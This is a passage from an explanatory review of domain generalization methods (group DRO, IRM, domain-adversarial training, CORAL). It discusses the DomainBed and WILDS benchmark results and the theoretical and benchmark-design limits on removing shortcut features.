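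Domain-adversarial training is the source penalty from the COVID-19 experiments. It removes features that reveal the source by minimising the label loss minus λ times the loss of a classifier that predicts the source. If one collection has 40% cows, another has 10%, and a tint distinguishes them, the penalty discourages using the tint. It also discourages using shape somewhat, because 44% of the animals in the first collection look cow-shaped and only 26% in the second. But if half the animals in each collection are cows, the penalty doesn't affect the background shortcut, because grass gives no information about the source. Half the pictures in each collection show grass, whether the background agrees with the label 95% of the time or 15%.

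The table summarises what the three objectives do in the worked model, assuming a flexible network and a well-chosen λ.

| Why plain pooling fails | Group DRO | IRM | Domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source that reverses the shortcut is too small | Helps | Helps | No help |
| The shortcut works in both sources, at 95% and 85% | No help | Helps | No help |
| A tint reveals which source has more cows | No help | No help | Helps |
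| A tint allows a separate background rule for each source | No help | No help | No help |

In the last row, the two-part rule is wrong on at most 15% of either source, so group DRO selects it over shape. The rule predicts "cow" equally often in both sources, so its output doesn't reveal the source. It can also satisfy IRM by being 95% confident on untinted pictures and 85% confident on tinted ones, because those confidence levels are correct in each source.

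*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if a shortcut is equally strong in every source, the training data contain no evidence that it is unstable. None of these objectives can then identify the shortcut.

### DomainBed

By 2020, dozens of papers had reported improvements over plain pooling, but they used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed. It compares plain pooling with 13 other methods on seven image datasets:

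- Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST contain handwritten digits with artificial colours or rotations.
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show objects in different visual styles, such as photographs and drawings.
- VLCS combines four of the photograph collections that Torralba and Efros compared.
- Terra Incognita has pictures of wildlife from cameras at four locations.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz withheld each source in turn and trained on the others. For each withheld source, they tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method, including plain pooling. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 58,000 networks in all.

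The table gives the average accuracy on unseen sources for five of the methods. CORAL, which performed best overall, makes the averages and correlations of the features match across sources.

| Method | Settings chosen by in-pool test | Settings chosen by LODO | Settings chosen on the unseen source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
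| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats plain pooling by more than one point, but in their own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points when they use LODO to choose the settings. They found no statistically significant improvement over plain pooling, though, and the rankings can change a lot when the study is repeated. A method called MMD had the best LODO-selected average (64.7%) in the first version of the paper (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) but the second worst (60.7%) in the published version.

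Weak baselines probably explain some of the improvements reported earlier for special methods. On four datasets with published results, careful plain pooling averaged 81.9%, while the best published competitor for each dataset averaged 81.6%. Plain pooling was still less accurate on PACS, at 85.5% compared with 87.8%. Some earlier work had used a smaller network, ResNet-18. Replacing it with ResNet-50 raised plain pooling's accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any special method gained over plain pooling.

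### Choosing settings without the unseen source

Most of these methods behave like plain pooling at some setting, for example when λ is zero. A tie with plain pooling may therefore mean either that the method doesn't work or that the selection procedure picked one of those settings.

Both procedures available to a developer, in-pool testing and LODO, can do this. In the photographers' pool with agreement of 95% and 85%, the background rule scores 90% on an in-pool test and shape scores 80%, so a λ too small to remove the shortcut gets the better score. LODO can't distinguish between values of λ here, because withholding one of the two sources leaves IRM with a single source, where its condition rules nothing out, and every λ scores 90%. Labelled pictures from the third photographer would show which values of λ remove the shortcut, since the background rule does no better than chance on them.

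Colored MNIST has the same structure. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source, 80% in another and 10% in the third, while the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. When the third source is withheld, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training sources. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by an in-pool test, plain pooling averaged 51.5% accuracy and IRM 52.0%. When they chose settings on the unseen source, plain pooling reached 57.8% and IRM 67.7%. So IRM can remove this shortcut, but a developer without labelled data from the unseen source wouldn't know which setting to use.

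Better selection of settings would not have made IRM match plain pooling on the other six datasets. Even with settings chosen on the unseen source, it averaged 3.7 points lower, and more than half of that deficit came from DomainNet.

For plain pooling, choosing settings by LODO gave an average score 3.4 points lower than choosing them by the in-pool test, and more than half of the difference came from Colored MNIST. LODO imitates the arrival of a new source, but each setting is evaluated using models trained on one fewer source. In the electrocardiogram study, LODO gave much less optimistic estimates than in-pool tests, but that doesn't make it better at ranking settings.

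Ordinary training settings can matter as much as λ. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2023) trained a network on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, with and without a slight penalty on large weights. The penalty raised accuracy on new CIFAR10 pictures from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they fitted a linear classifier to the network's features for a related task with 100 classes, the penalty lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they trained the network on the 100-class task and fitted the classifier for the ten-class task, the penalty lowered accuracy by only three points. They suggest that training discards features that add nothing on the original data, even if those features would be useful elsewhere. The new task had different labels, so this is a bigger change than moving to another hospital.

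Researchers can also unintentionally leak information about the test source. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that this can still happen under DomainBed's rules, through the range of settings researchers choose to search. It recommends testing each trained model on several unseen sources.

### WILDS and naturally occurring shifts

Few developers need a model that recognises cartoons after training only on photographs. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, anyone who does could label a few cartoons. The WILDS benchmark instead uses shifts that arise in practice. Its ten datasets include tissue slides from five hospitals, wildlife pictures from 323 cameras, reviews by 2,586 shoppers and code from 8,421 software repositories.

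Koh and colleagues separate two problems, matching the second and third claims behind pooling. The first is testing on sources absent from training, where the usual goal is a low average error. The second is testing on groups that were present in training, where the goal is a low error on the worst group. Some datasets combine both. Standard training did substantially worse under distribution shift on all ten datasets, and the existing methods they tried did not close the gap.

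WILDS includes datasets on which the shift causes a large drop in performance. It leaves out several others that were tested and didn't show one, including reviews from different product categories and driving scenes from different places. WILDS therefore can't show how often a new source causes a large drop. A drop also doesn't prove that a shortcut is responsible, since the new source may be harder or have different labels. In those cases, removing a shortcut would not close the gap.

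### How many sources IRM needs

IRM has a more basic limit than the choice of λ. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two sets of features, invariant and spurious. The invariant features are normally distributed with mean y × μ_c and the same spread in every source. The spurious features are normally distributed with mean y × μ_e, and both μ_e and the spread can differ between sources. The classifier's input is a mixture of the two sets.

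If the mixture is linear with d spurious dimensions, IRM recovers the best invariant rule when there are more than d sources. With d sources or fewer, its solution relies on spurious features, and some rule that uses only spurious features has a lower training loss than the best invariant rule.

Suppose, for example, that there are two spurious features with equal spread everywhere. Their means for cows are 3 and 1 in source 1, and 1 and 3 in source 2. For horses, the signs are reversed. Either feature alone is a stronger clue in one source than in the other, so IRM rejects it. But their sum has a mean of 4 for cows in both sources, so the same classifier is best in both and IRM accepts it. If a third source has means of 1 and 1, the sum there is only 2, and IRM rejects the sum too. No other combination of the two features is an equally strong clue in all three sources. In general, each source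 adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and each spurious dimension adds one weight that can be adjusted to satisfy those equations.

According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the tumour-detection task in WILDS trains on slides from three hospitals, and the possible shortcuts include staining and sample collection. Three sources would cover at most two spurious dimensions, and staining alone could easily vary along more than two. The hospital signal was also spread over many features in Compton and colleagues' X-ray networks.

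The exact threshold assumes normally distributed features that are mixed linearly, a binary label, unlimited data from each source, and the same prevalence in every source. Prevalence differed widely among the pneumonia hospitals. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) notes that the penalty form of IRM can fail in more general linear problems. Its proposed replacement doesn't need normally distributed features or binary labels, but it still needs more sources than spurious dimensions.

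Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for non-linear mixtures, a rule can come very close to satisfying IRM's penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the best invariant rule on the training sources, yet still rely on spurious features in a sufficiently different source. If the spurious correlations reverse there, the rule's accuracy is almost zero. They do not prove that training will find such a rule.

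Developers can also check for unstable features after training. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes measuring a trained model's sensitivity to each feature across several data sources. In the paper's linear model, this sensitivity varies between sources for spurious features but not for causal ones. This test and IRM each catch some features that the other misses, depending on how the sources differ.

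### Whether the benchmarks reward removing shortcuts

Perhaps the special methods tie with plain pooling because relying on shortcuts does not hurt accuracy on the benchmarks. In the worked model, a rule based on shape is 80% accurate everywhere, while the background rule is as accurate as the background's rate of agreement with the label. If that rate is 85% in the unseen source, the shortcut is weaker than in source 1 but still more accurate than shape, so a method that removed it would score lower. Removing it would improve the score only if the rate were below 80%.

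In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive general conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. On many benchmarks, models with higher in-pool accuracy are also more accurate on unseen sources, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This pattern disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited show the pattern, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features. They recommend looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic.

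Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example from Sanmi Koyejo. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If most collapsed-lung patients in the unseen hospital's images also have tubes, the shortcut raises the model's score there. The test would need to include untreated patients to show that the model relies on tubes.

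Average performance on the unseen source can also hide examples on which the shortcut does harm. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models for each of several benchmarks. They searched the unseen source for examples on which models with higher in-pool accuracy performed worse, and checked the result with separate models.

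In one test, researchers trained 1,800 models on X-rays pooled from four collections and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which was not in the pool. Across all 71,433 test images, the models' accuracy on the pooled collections and their accuracy on MIMIC-CXR had a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images (77%), the correlation was −0.60. For example, models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining. The size of the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation varied by benchmark. It contained about 40% of the slides from one WILDS hospital, but only 6% of the sketches in PACS.

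The search selects for negative correlation, so finding a few examples would mean little. The X-ray subset is stronger evidence because it is large and because random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. But shortcuts may not be the only cause, since labelling differs between X-ray collections. A model that learns the pool's labelling conventions more precisely may match MIMIC-CXR's labels less often.

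These criticisms weaken the evidence against special methods but don't show that the methods work. A benchmark with no harmful shortcut can't distinguish a good remedy from a useless one. Colored MNIST does contain such a shortcut, but IRM clearly beat plain pooling there only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using data from the unseen source.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Salaudeen and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and report that no method has consistently beaten plain pooling on DomainBed or WILDS. The largest recent gains come from methods that have some data from the new source. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) presents a method that uses a small number of unlabelled examples from the new source. Its accuracy there was higher than plain pooling's by 38.9 points for birds with misleading backgrounds,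 49.5 points for celebrity portraits and 6.6 points for Colored MNIST. Most of the older methods tested in the paper did poorly, and some did worse than plain pooling. According to the paper, domain-adversarial training failed because it matches overall feature distributions, which can preserve a background shortcut, as in the worked model.

Methods that rely on unlabelled data can also be fragile. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied methods that train several models to fit the same labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data, so that one of them should rely on the true feature. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the shortcut's strength in the unlabelled data was not what the method needed. Using the second-best choice of network and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

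Large pretrained models have raised scores much more than DomainBed's special methods did. The top accuracy on HyperAI's undated leaderboard, *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, is 65.5%, compared with 40.9% for plain pooling in DomainBed. Most of the leading entries start from CLIP, while DomainBed used a network pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining may explain most of the difference. The top entry, PromptStyler, uses no training images from the benchmark's sources. However, CLIP's web data probably included many sketches and clip-art images, so CLIP had already been trained on these styles.

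More varied training data can help pretrained models even without a special training objective. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples where a shortcut misleads. Accuracy on unseen kinds of shortcut rose as training covered more kinds. But accuracy fell on ordinary examples, so the models may have learned a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer.

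Adding the right source can also matter more than the choice of method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth source to Colored MNIST and compared accuracy on the worst source with the median. Accuracy on the worst source stayed far below the median with every baseline method when colour mostly agreed with the label in the added source, but came much closer when colour mostly disagreed with the label. The researchers could build that more useful source because they knew that colour was the shortcut.
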